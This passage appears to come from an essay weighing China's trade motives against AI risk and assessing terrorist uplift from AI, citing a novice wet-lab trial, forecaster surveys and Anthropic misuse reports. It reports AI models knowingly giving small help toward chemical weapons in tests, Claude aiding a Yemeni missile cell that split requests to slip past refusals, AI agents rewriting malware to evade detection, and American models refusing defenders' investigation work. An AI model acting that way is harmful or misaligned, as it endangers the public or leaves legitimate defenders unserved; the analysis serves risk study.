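| The rival conquers or overthrows other governments | Reduces it, as long as trade pays better than conquest |
| The rival gains influence and others imitate it | Increases it, since exports bring wealth, contacts and prestige |
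| The rival's regime becomes too secure to overthrow | Does little to reduce it, and export earnings may add to it |

He thinks most of the warnings are about conquest, and he considers them unfounded. In his view, a regime secure against overthrow is a loss mainly for people who want to overthrow it, and he thinks Amodei's warning that AI could free autocrats from depending on human enforcers suggests such a wish. This is a little unfair to Amodei, because a person can dread a permanent dictatorship for what it would do to the people living under it, without wanting to invade.

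The loss of influence is harder to dismiss, and Chinese exports make it more likely. How bad it would be depends on how other countries use Chinese systems. A Brazilian company can use Qwen to answer customers' emails without endorsing one-party rule. It would be more worrying if governments bought Chinese systems for surveillance and censorship, but that loss of influence would still be much less serious than subjection.

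### China's record abroad

Panickssery supports his view of conquest with China's record. He says that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, whereas America has more than 700 bases and a worldwide network of allies. China spends 1.7 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share. It is the only nuclear power that promises unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons first, and it settled most of its border disputes in central and south-east Asia peacefully, often accepting the smaller part of the territory.

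Some of this is wrong. Readers replying to *China Derangement Syndrome* pointed out that a Chinese fleet under Admiral Zheng He attacked a kingdom in Sri Lanka in the 15th century. The claim about covert means is false for the Mao era, when China armed and trained communist rebels in Burma. Panickssery's figure for American foreign aid, 1.2 per cent of GDP, is several times too high and looks like aid's share of the federal budget. China spends 1.7 per cent of its GDP on its military, but its economy is so large that this is still the world's second-largest military budget.

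The word "non-bordering" also excludes most of the wars that communist China has fought. It fought in Korea from 1950, against India in 1962 and against Soviet troops on the border in 1969. In February 1979 it invaded Vietnam, mainly to punish the Vietnamese for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia, and withdrew about a month later. One reader observed that a country trying to conquer the world might well start with its neighbours.

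However, the timing of China's opening to trade gives the commercial-motive argument some support. China began opening its economy to foreign trade in late 1978 and has not fought a full-scale war since 1979. Trade may have restrained it, but so may American power in the Pacific or the greater caution of Mao's successors.

In the South China Sea, China has used force without going to war. It took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988. In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal after a stand-off with the Philippines. It rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that its sweeping claims to the sea's resources had no legal basis, and it has built runways on artificial islands. For much of this time Vietnam and the Philippines have been good customers. China sold to them rather than destroying them, but it also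 put pressure on them where it judged that they would go on trading anyway.

Taiwan is the largest omission from Panickssery's original post. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, although the two economies trade heavily. Panickssery replied to his critics that the dispute doesn't threaten the West, and another reader added that Beijing sees Taiwan as an internal matter left over from a civil war it considers unfinished. That may be a fair account of Beijing's motives, but a war over Taiwan could still harm other countries by drawing in the United States and cutting off much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

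The best objection to Panickssery's case is one he raises himself: if countries generally become aggressive once they are strong enough, China's past restraint shows only that it was weak. In 1895 the United States had a small army and had hardly left its continent, so a European could have dismissed its industrial growth. Three years later it took the Philippines from Spain. One reader compared China's restraint to a saying often credited to Deng Xiaoping about hiding one's strength and biding one's time. Past behaviour can't settle the question, because a country waiting until it was strong enough to attack would look peaceful until then. China's record is still a reason to doubt that it has long wanted to conquer territory overseas.

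### Theories of trade and peace

The English journalist Norman Angell made the idea that trade makes war unprofitable famous in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that an industrial country's wealth lies in credit and contracts, which an invader ruins by trying to seize them, so even the victor ends up poorer. The First World War, which began four years later, did not refute him, because he had claimed that war was futile, not impossible. But it did show that governments may fight even when fighting makes them poorer, which counts against the third premise of the commercial-motive argument.

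Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) gives a statistical version of this argument, attributing much of the peace between rich democracies to economic development, open capital markets and shared interests. In a developed economy, land matters less than skill and capital, which are hard to take by force. Countries with open capital markets can also show they are serious without fighting, because threats that frighten investors are costly to the government that makes them.

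Realists, by contrast, think that states care most about power and security. Snyder's *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015) summarises their view that economic interdependence makes states vulnerable, and that a state may try to escape this vulnerability by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Snyder finds considerable evidence for both views.

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tries to reconcile them. He argues that trade restrains a government only while it expects the trade to continue. If leaders expect others to cut them off, heavy trade today makes them more dangerous, because they have more to lose by waiting. Modern Diplomacy's *International Conflicts from the View of Trade Expectations Theory* (2020) gives the example of Japan, whose attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941 both owed much to fears about future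 access to raw materials and trade. Copeland's *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) applies the idea to Russia and to China, which had just stepped up its military threats over Taiwan.

Copeland tested the theory on 40 crises and wars between 1790 and 1991, and claimed support in 86.7 per cent of them. Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, objects that the sample contains only conflicts and the years leading up to them, so it leaves out pairs of countries that stayed at peace, such as Britain and America after 1896. If trade helped to keep them at peace, Copeland's method would not detect it, and his book may understate how well trade restrains countries from war. Fordham also thinks Copeland has rediscovered the liberal argument, which was always about losing future trade. Gartzke makes the same criticism. All three still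 agree that a government deciding on war should care about the trade it expects to have rather than its past trade.

Export controls affect those expectations. Graylin says that Chinese policy documents are full of phrases about being choked at the neck and needing technology that is "autonomous and controllable", which he takes as a sign of fear. On Copeland's theory, each new American restriction leads Beijing to expect that it will be able to buy less in future, which weakens one reason for keeping the peace.

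The comparison with Japan in 1941 is only partly apt. Japan was cut off from oil its navy needed to sail, whereas China can run most of its economy without Nvidia's best chips and has turned down some that Washington offered. China also sells to the whole world, and controls on AI chips affect a small part of that trade. The controls would matter more if they convinced Beijing that Washington meant to stop China's growth altogether.

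### When conquest would pay

A small calculation shows what the commercial-motive argument depends on. Let *T* be the value a state expects from peaceful trade and *W* the value of conquest if it succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds and *k* the cost of trying. If attacking means giving up the trade, conquest pays better when

*p* × *W* − *k* > *T*, or equivalently *p* > (*T* + *k*) / *W*.

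Suppose trade is worth 30 to a state and a successful conquest is worth 100. If an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success and would bring losses of 40, its expected value is 20 − 40 = −20, so the state trades. If the chance is 90 per cent and the losses are 10, the expected value is 90 − 10 = 80. That is more than trade is worth, so a state that cares only about gain will attack. These numbers, like the others in this table, are invented.

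| Situation | Value of trade | Chance of success | Cost of attack | Value of attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest is hard | 30 | 20% | 40 | −20 | Trade |
| AI makes conquest easy | 30 | 90% | 10 | 80 | Attack |
| AI helps the attacker somewhat | 30 | 60% | 40 | 20 | Trade |
| The same, but controls reduce expected trade | 10 | 60% | 40 | 20 | Attack |
| Controls reduce expected trade and the attacker's AI | 10 | 45% | 40 | 5 | Trade |

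The last two rows show why export controls are hard to judge. The controls make peace less valuable to China, as Copeland's theory suggests, but they may also make an attack less likely to succeed. The first effect makes war more likely and the second makes it less likely, so considering only one of them is misleading. Controls on the chips needed to train frontier models reduce *p* more, and *T* less, than a ban on ordinary Chinese exports would.

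Trade may also restrain an attacker less than *T* suggests, because countries at war often go on trading. Foreign Affairs' *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* points out that Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for nearly three years after the 2022 invasion. If an attacker expects to keep 20 of its 30 units of trade, by selling to neutral countries or even to the enemy, an attack that costs 40 units needs a 50 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 70 per cent.

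AI could move a state from the first row to the second, as people who expect it to give a decisive strategic advantage predict. A reader of Panickssery's post argued that if China alone had superintelligence and could take over the world easily and at almost no cost, "obviously they would do so". "Obviously" is too strong, because America was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But America had few bombs at first and would have faced a vast Soviet army in Europe, so its cost would have been far higher than 10.

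The commercial-motive argument is therefore a good reply to the fear of moderately better Chinese AI, but not to the fear of overwhelming Chinese AI. The scenario in the second row requires a way to overcome nuclear weapons, and Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence would find one before rivals noticed and intervened. As long as that is right, *k* includes the chance that the attacker loses its own cities, which no plausible gain from conquest would outweigh.

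### Customers that machines make unnecessary

A state sells abroad largely to buy what it can't make cheaply at home. If AI and robots let China make nearly everything itself, it would gain less from foreign customers and from peace with them. China already installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, by Graylin's figures. He also expects competition to push profits from selling AI models towards zero, so AI exports may not make up for the lost value of foreign trade.

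Automation could also undo part of Gartzke's capitalist peace. An invader can't easily use a country's engineers if they leave or refuse to work. It could much more easily use data centres, power stations and automated factories, if they survived the fighting. Mines and farmland would also become relatively more valuable once labour was cheap.

But automation also reduces the value of conquest, because a country that can make almost anything has less to gain by seizing other people's factories. Suppose automation halves both the value of trade, to 15, and the value of conquest, to 50. If an attack costs 10, it now needs a 50 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 40 per cent before automation. If it costs 40, it is never worthwhile. If automation halves only the value of trade, the required chance at the lower cost falls from 40 to 25 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest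 where AI makes customers unnecessary but something scarce, such as copper or oil, still lies in another country, although buying it is usually cheaper than fighting for it.

### Selling as a way to gain control

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how trade can give one country power over others. Many economic networks run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for payments abroad. America has used SWIFT's data to trace money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

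A model that a customer uses over the internet is a hub of this kind, because the developer can read the requests and refuse service. Graylin says that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to the leading American commercial models, then restored it three weeks later. Any foreign company that had built its business on those models learned that the US government could cut it off.

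Sellers have much less control over models whose weights are published. For example, Alibaba cannot monitor or switch off a copy of Qwen on a customer's own computers. Publishing weights, which is how Chinese companies prefer to reach foreign users, is therefore a poor tool for coercion, and that may be part of its appeal to buyers. But Graylin expects Chinese companies eventually to offer complete systems, with Chinese chips as well as models, and buyers would then depend on China for spare parts and upgrades. Limits on downloading weights would also push foreign users towards services that run in China's data centres.

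America has similar aims. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes offsetting the cost of restricting trade with China by opening new markets for American companies and building a combined market with friendly countries that is at least as large as China's. The commercial-motive argument separates selling from power more sharply than either government does.

Dependence on a seller is less bad than conquest, and buyers can reduce it by keeping a second supplier. But it can also reduce the consequences of aggression for the seller. Johnson (2023), in *American Firms Should Leave China*, notes that the European Union was very reluctant to stop buying Russian energy and paid Russia €140 billion in the first year or so after the invasion of Ukraine. The threat of losing these customers did not deter Russia from invading, because they found it hard to stop buying.

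A state that wants customers in another country has no reason to destroy them, but it may have reasons to coerce them, even by force. Britain fought China from 1839 to 1842 largely to keep its merchants selling opium there, and the peace treaty opened five Chinese ports to British trade. Fordham mentions research on a similar pattern, in which a country intervenes abroad against people who threaten a valuable trading relationship.

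### What the buyers do

A company that seeks as many users as possible will also reach some who want to kill people. The commercial-motive argument addresses only the seller's intentions, not the customers'. The commercial motive may even increase the danger, since the seller gets the income and goodwill while strangers bear most of the harm.

Graylin concedes that Chinese models answered risky biology questions much more readily than American models did in government tests, and that about half of China's main developers release their models without publishing any safety results. He blames this partly on American export controls, which he says left the companies short of computing power and led them to put capability ahead of safety. The companies may just as well have done so because safety testing brings in few customers.

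He also has evidence on the other side. The strongest Chinese open model scored about half as well as the leading American model on tests of hacking ability. Cheap, unrestricted models also help defenders as well as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American commercial models refused to help investigate because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers, and Hugging Face contained the attack with a Chinese open model running on its own computers.

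The Chinese government has its own reasons to care who uses Chinese models, since an attacker who downloads one can use it against Chinese hospitals and power stations. The officials who want to limit downloads may have this in mind. Someone who stops worrying about China because it only wants to sell its models should worry more about the terrorists and criminals who use them, because trade does not restrain those users.

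### Territory and survival

States also want things that neither selling nor destroying provides. A government may want a piece of territory because it regards the land as part of the nation or because its claim to rule depends on getting it back. Taiwan matters to the Chinese Communist Party in this way. In the calculation, this would raise *W* for Taiwan far above anything the island could earn, and a level of trade more than enough to prevent a war with Brazil might not prevent one over Taiwan.

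Rulers also put their own survival first. A party that expected to fall from power after losing Taiwan, or after an economic collapse it could blame on foreigners, might accept a ruinous war despite poor odds of winning. Fordham suggests that something like this happened in Japan. By 1941, after years of assassinations that helped decide who held office, its leaders cared so much about Japan's standing as a great power that they began a war many of them expected to lose. A model that weighs trade against conquest can explain that choice only if it counts status as a large gain.

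The same concern for survival can make a ruling party cautious. A party that fears losing power has little reason to risk nuclear war to rule Americans, and good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. It would also be wary of losing the export jobs that keep its people content.

Recent years have weakened the case that trade will keep the peace between America and China. Graylin, who spent his career doing business across the Pacific, says he expected commerce to be a stabilising force but has found it "far weaker than I assumed". He says both countries have cut economic ties despite losses that should, in theory, have deterred them, because nationalism keeps overriding economic self-interest. He still wants more commerce, since people who do business together can call each other in a crisis. But to prevent disaster, he now relies more on arrangements for dealing with dangers that both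 countries share, which don't require trust as long as each side understands its own interests.

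## Why terrorists differ from states, and what AI adds to their abilities

A government loses trade if it attacks its customers and risks its own cities if it attacks a nuclear power. Terrorist groups usually have no exports or cities to lose. In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (MIT Technology Review, January 2025), Graylin and Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, argue from this difference that extremists and other rogue groups pose a greater danger with advanced AI than China does. In their view, China has to be careful about using AI against American interests, much as it has to be careful with nuclear weapons, whereas extremists would have little reason to hesitate.

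That claim is about willingness to do harm, but danger also depends on ability. Most terrorists have fewer reasons for restraint than China's army, which has strong ones, but they couldn't do the enormous damage that it could. Graylin and Triolo's conclusion therefore depends on whether AI gives people willing to do such damage an ability that only states have had until now.

### Why threats restrain governments more

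A threat of retaliation deters an attacker who expects to be identified, has something the victim can destroy, and cares about losing it. Governments usually meet all three conditions. They have a capital, an army and a tax base in known places, and their leaders want to stay in power. A terrorist group of twenty people in rented flats can hide and has little for the victim to destroy, and some of its members may intend to die in the attack. Retaliation may then mostly harm uninvolved people, which can bring the group recruits.

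The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 hurt Afghanistan's Taliban government much faster than it hurt al-Qaeda, the terrorist group the Taliban sheltered. The Taliban lost Kabul within about five weeks of the first American air strikes, while al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, escaped and lived for almost ten more years. A biological attack would be harder to respond to, because an outbreak can look natural and people may fall ill long after the attacker has left. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI took nearly seven years to name the man it held responsible, Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

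Like states, many terrorist groups have something to lose. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that most groups want something political, such as autonomy for a region, and that a government can threaten to deny it to them. Groups also depend on financiers, foreign governments that supply weapons, and others who have more to lose than the bombers. A group that governs territory is nearly as exposed to retaliation as a state, although Hamas, which governed Gaza, attacked Israel in October 2023 knowing that Israel could strike back. The hardest people to deter are lone attackers who expect to die and small sects that would welcome a catastrophe.

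### Who wants to kill on a large scale

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the American think tank RAND, wrote in 1975 that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. On this view they kill to draw attention to a cause, and killing too many people damages it. In August 1998 the Real IRA, which wanted to keep fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. The attack revolted many Irish republicans too, and the group declared a ceasefire within weeks.

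Max Abrahms found a similar pattern in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He examined 28 groups that the American government lists as terrorist organisations and judged that they had achieved only three of their 42 policy aims. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed. This gives political groups a reason for restraint, provided their leaders can see the pattern and care about achieving their aims.

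Some terrorists plainly want mass casualties. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 and would have been glad to kill more. In 2006 Jenkins revised his earlier claim about terrorists, writing that many now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer's *The Nature of the Beast* (2008) compared 395 groups and found that those that were large, had many allies, held territory or had religious aims tended to be deadlier. Several of those traits also give a group something to lose, so the deadliest groups are not always the hardest to deter.

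Terrorists who want to kill thousands of enemies may not want to start an epidemic, because a contagious disease would spread to their own followers, whereas they can more or less choose whom a bomb kills. Probably far fewer people would knowingly start an epidemic than would bomb a train, though nobody has a good estimate of either number.

People also rarely have both the motive and the skill for a biological attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says there is "so little" terrorism because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do seldom have the biological expertise. Someone with the patience to earn a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a family to protect. Amodei fears that AI will give that expertise to malicious but otherwise average people. If the FBI was right about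 Ivins, at least one person has already had both motive and skill without AI.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group that both wanted mass death and had the means to pursue it. The leader of this Japanese religious sect, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war. By the early 1990s the sect had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained scientists, as well as great wealth and its own laboratories. It tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. An attack with a chemical weapon in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people. Another on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 within months and injured thousands, though the sect had hoped to kill far more.

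*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig and colleagues, draws on prison interviews with former members of the sect and describes a biological weapons programme that failed for practical reasons. The sect worked with harmless bacteria, production went wrong, and its scientists had book learning but little hands-on skill. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, also gave important jobs to people he trusted rather than to the best qualified.

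A capable AI adviser might have corrected some of this. The scientists could have used it to identify plans that would fail and to work out why an experiment had gone wrong. It could not have given them practical laboratory skill, and the group's guru, who believed his own prophecies, could have overruled its advice. Aum is one case, but most terrorist groups have less money, less space and fewer scientists, so they would start at a greater disadvantage.

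### Four factors in the risk

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a working model in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and threat consists of intent and capability. For terrorism, a simpler version multiplies four quantities. Let *N* be the number of people or groups who want to kill on a large scale, *a* the share of them who try in a given year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the deaths a success causes. The expected deaths per year are

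*N* × *a* × *s* × *h*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people intend to carry out a mass-casualty attack, 1 per cent of them try each year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success kills 100,000 people. That gives ten attempts a year, one success a century and an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the average rises to 2,000. If it also makes an attack look feasible, so that twice as many people try, the average rises to 4,000.

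| Factor | What keeps it low | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| People who intend mass killing (*N*) | Few people want it, and it would harm most political causes | Probably little, unless chatbots encourage violent people or help to recruit them |
| Share who try (*a*) | The project looks difficult, expensive and likely to end in arrest | A helpful model could make it look possible, even to people who would then fail |
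| Chance of success (*s*) | Attackers lack skill, materials, equipment and time | A model can plan, explain and diagnose failures, but cannot do the manual work |
| Harm from a success (*h*) | Few attackers can make anything that spreads widely, and health services respond | A model could help experts make something worse, or help defenders detect and treat it |

Almost all the experimental evidence concerns *s*, mostly for novices. Nobody can run a trial on whether AI makes people want to kill. Studying *h* would mean asking experts to try to make a pathogen worse, which is itself dangerous.

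### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous questions were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely.

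The participants all received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but no training in laboratory methods. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people less likely to succeed. The result is also compatible with a real benefit, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

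AI seems to have helped more with parts of the work. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 cases more people reached the step with AI than without it. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a large benefit.

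*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected forecasts of the result from 77 people. The median forecast was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists, who should have been best placed to predict the result, were the least accurate, expecting 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8 and 16 per cent.

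Part of the explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and novices are poorly equipped to notice such errors. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what careful handling looks like.

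Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to distinguish failures caused by bad advice from those caused by poor manual skill. They looked at one task that begins with a decision a person can make at a computer. In the AI group, only 29 people started the manual work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them (41 per cent) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several options and then used a wrong one. Including them made the manual work look like the obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 finished.

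So practical skill may be less of a barrier than the trial first suggested. But the 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who got the decision right may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan.

### How small gains could multiply

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can end the project. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances for each. With five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI multiplies each chance by 1.4, to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises to about 17 per cent, more than five times as high. AI that seems to help only modestly with each step could therefore make the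 whole project much more likely to succeed.

The trial did not show this compounding. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three steps, it would multiply the chance of overall success by about 2.7. But the statistical model that produced the 1.4 estimate put the effect on completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and the observed completion rate was slightly lower with AI. The 1.4 is also a prediction about a typical task, and its uncertainty compounds across steps. Using the ends of its interval for all three steps gives a range from 0.4 to 18 times the original chance of success.

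The steps in a project are seldom independent. Careful people tend to succeed at one after another, so helping everyone a little at each step may not produce many more who finish. One very hard step can also limit the benefit of help with the others. If people complete two steps 90 per cent of the time and a third 5 per cent of the time, their overall chance of success is about 4 per cent. An adviser who made the two easy steps almost certain would raise it only to about 5 per cent.

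The trial's participants did the tasks separately, with some of the materials supplied, and never carried their own work through from beginning to end. Active Site also provided the laboratory, which a terrorist would have to set up without attracting attention. These simplifications make 5 or 6 per cent too high an estimate of a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. But real attackers could work as a team for years instead of alone for eight weeks, and they might include someone with training.

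### Tests on a computer and newer models

AI adds much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI also beat experts who had used the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

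The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about why experiments fail, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and recent models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. Novices therefore miss some of what a model can do because they don't know what to ask or which answers to trust. This gap could shrink as people get used to the models, or as the models get better at prompting users for missing information, even if the models gain no new knowledge.

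Models have advanced well beyond those in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and respond better to badly worded questions. They reasonably conclude that a new trial could find more uplift, but they tested the models' advice, not what novices do with it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology tests are now too easy to distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk.

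Developers have become less sure that their models are safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says that tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research. It no longer has that assurance about its current models. Anthropic hasn't established that these models can give such help, only that it can't rule it out, and it doesn't claim to have measured uplift in a laboratory.

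A capable model helps terrorists only if it complies with their requests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some of its own tests where they operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons in these tests.

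OpenAI has moved its tests closer to ordinary laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw results from routine experiments, including unclear images and conflicting observations. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor but that models still fall short in some areas. Reading results correctly is part of finding out why an experiment failed, but the tasks don't involve guiding a novice or keeping cells alive.

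Nobody appears to have published a new laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, partly for practical reasons. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The same author wants such trials twice a year, but warns that this one covered only one kind of danger, a novice doing laboratory work with AI. The trial did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new.

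That omission may matter more than the missing trial of newer models. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and already has the practical skills, so the mistakes that stopped the novices would delay an expert less. There are few experts, and very few of them want to kill anyone. But those who do start with a much higher chance of success than novices, and AI could increase both that chance and the harm they do.

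### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning that AI had not helped novices complete the core tasks. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

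They then imagined a new trial in which 25 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. The median risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success only slightly more than doubled it. A likely reason is that much of the risk doesn't involve novices, since the question covered both attacks and accidents, including leaks from laboratories run by professionals.

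The forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk. In the first survey, a quarter of them put it at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. Their estimates moved closer together after they had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. They may have learned something, or they may have copied one another. The median forecast was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if the new trial took place in 2026, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. The forecasters made these cautious predictions just after being surprised by how little AI had helped.

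### What states and scientists have done with Claude

Developers can see how people actually use their AI, which adds to the evidence from trials of what people could do with it. Anthropic's September report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is.

Five of the cases concern biology, and none is clearly about terrorism. The users were working scientists, several with links to state or military research, who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Their work could lead to medicines or to weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In one case, the company's filters kept a researcher on its weakest models for weeks, and Anthropic judged that those models provided mostly clerical help. In another, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted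 a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, went further. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He may know more than Anthropic published, but the public evidence doesn't establish that anybody was developing a weapon. If he is right, the cases are direct evidence only about governments, which can also hire biologists, and indirect evidence about groups that can't.

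Six other cases involve conventional weapons or buying parts and information for them. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One Chinese user built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default targets to sites in Taiwan. In Russia, a small freelance team worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets without a person's approval. Both fit the pattern of states and their suppliers using AI for work they were already doing.

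The Yemeni case most closely matches the fear that a non-state actor will misuse AI. A cell in the north of the country used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The cell was working on a guided rocket and on missiles, including one with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude refused many requests but not all, partly because the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over separate sessions. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

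The Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controls most of northern Yemen, but the cell's location alone doesn't show whom it worked for. The Houthis also run a government and an army, and they had missiles long before Claude existed. Whoever was behind the cell, it already had hardware and expertise, so AI did not turn beginners into rocket engineers. AI did provide real uplift by replacing programmers the cell would otherwise have needed.

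### Why cyberattack is different

Breaking into computers requires no laboratory, rare materials or manual skill, and a model can both explain an attack and carry it out. An attacker often learns within seconds whether an attempt worked and loses little if it failed, while a failed biology experiment can waste weeks. The difficulty of putting knowledge into practice, which limited the novices in the trial, is therefore much smaller for cyberattacks.

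Documented misuse of AI is more advanced in hacking. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking operator, whom it links to state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the operator's tools, AI agents rewrote them until they were no longer detected. Criminals thought to belong to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. When the same criminals later stole the data of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all the work.

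Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents to work together, and no longer in technical skill. The company says that a politically motivated hacker, working alone with stolen access to its models, attacked several victims in a campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

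These findings are less precise than a trial's because Anthropic measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, without a comparison group of similar criminals who had no AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches abuse, though it has little to gain from inventing cases in which its own product helped criminals. The finding that AI helped the attackers is credible because the company could see AI agents carrying out steps of the attacks, but how much it helped is harder to judge.

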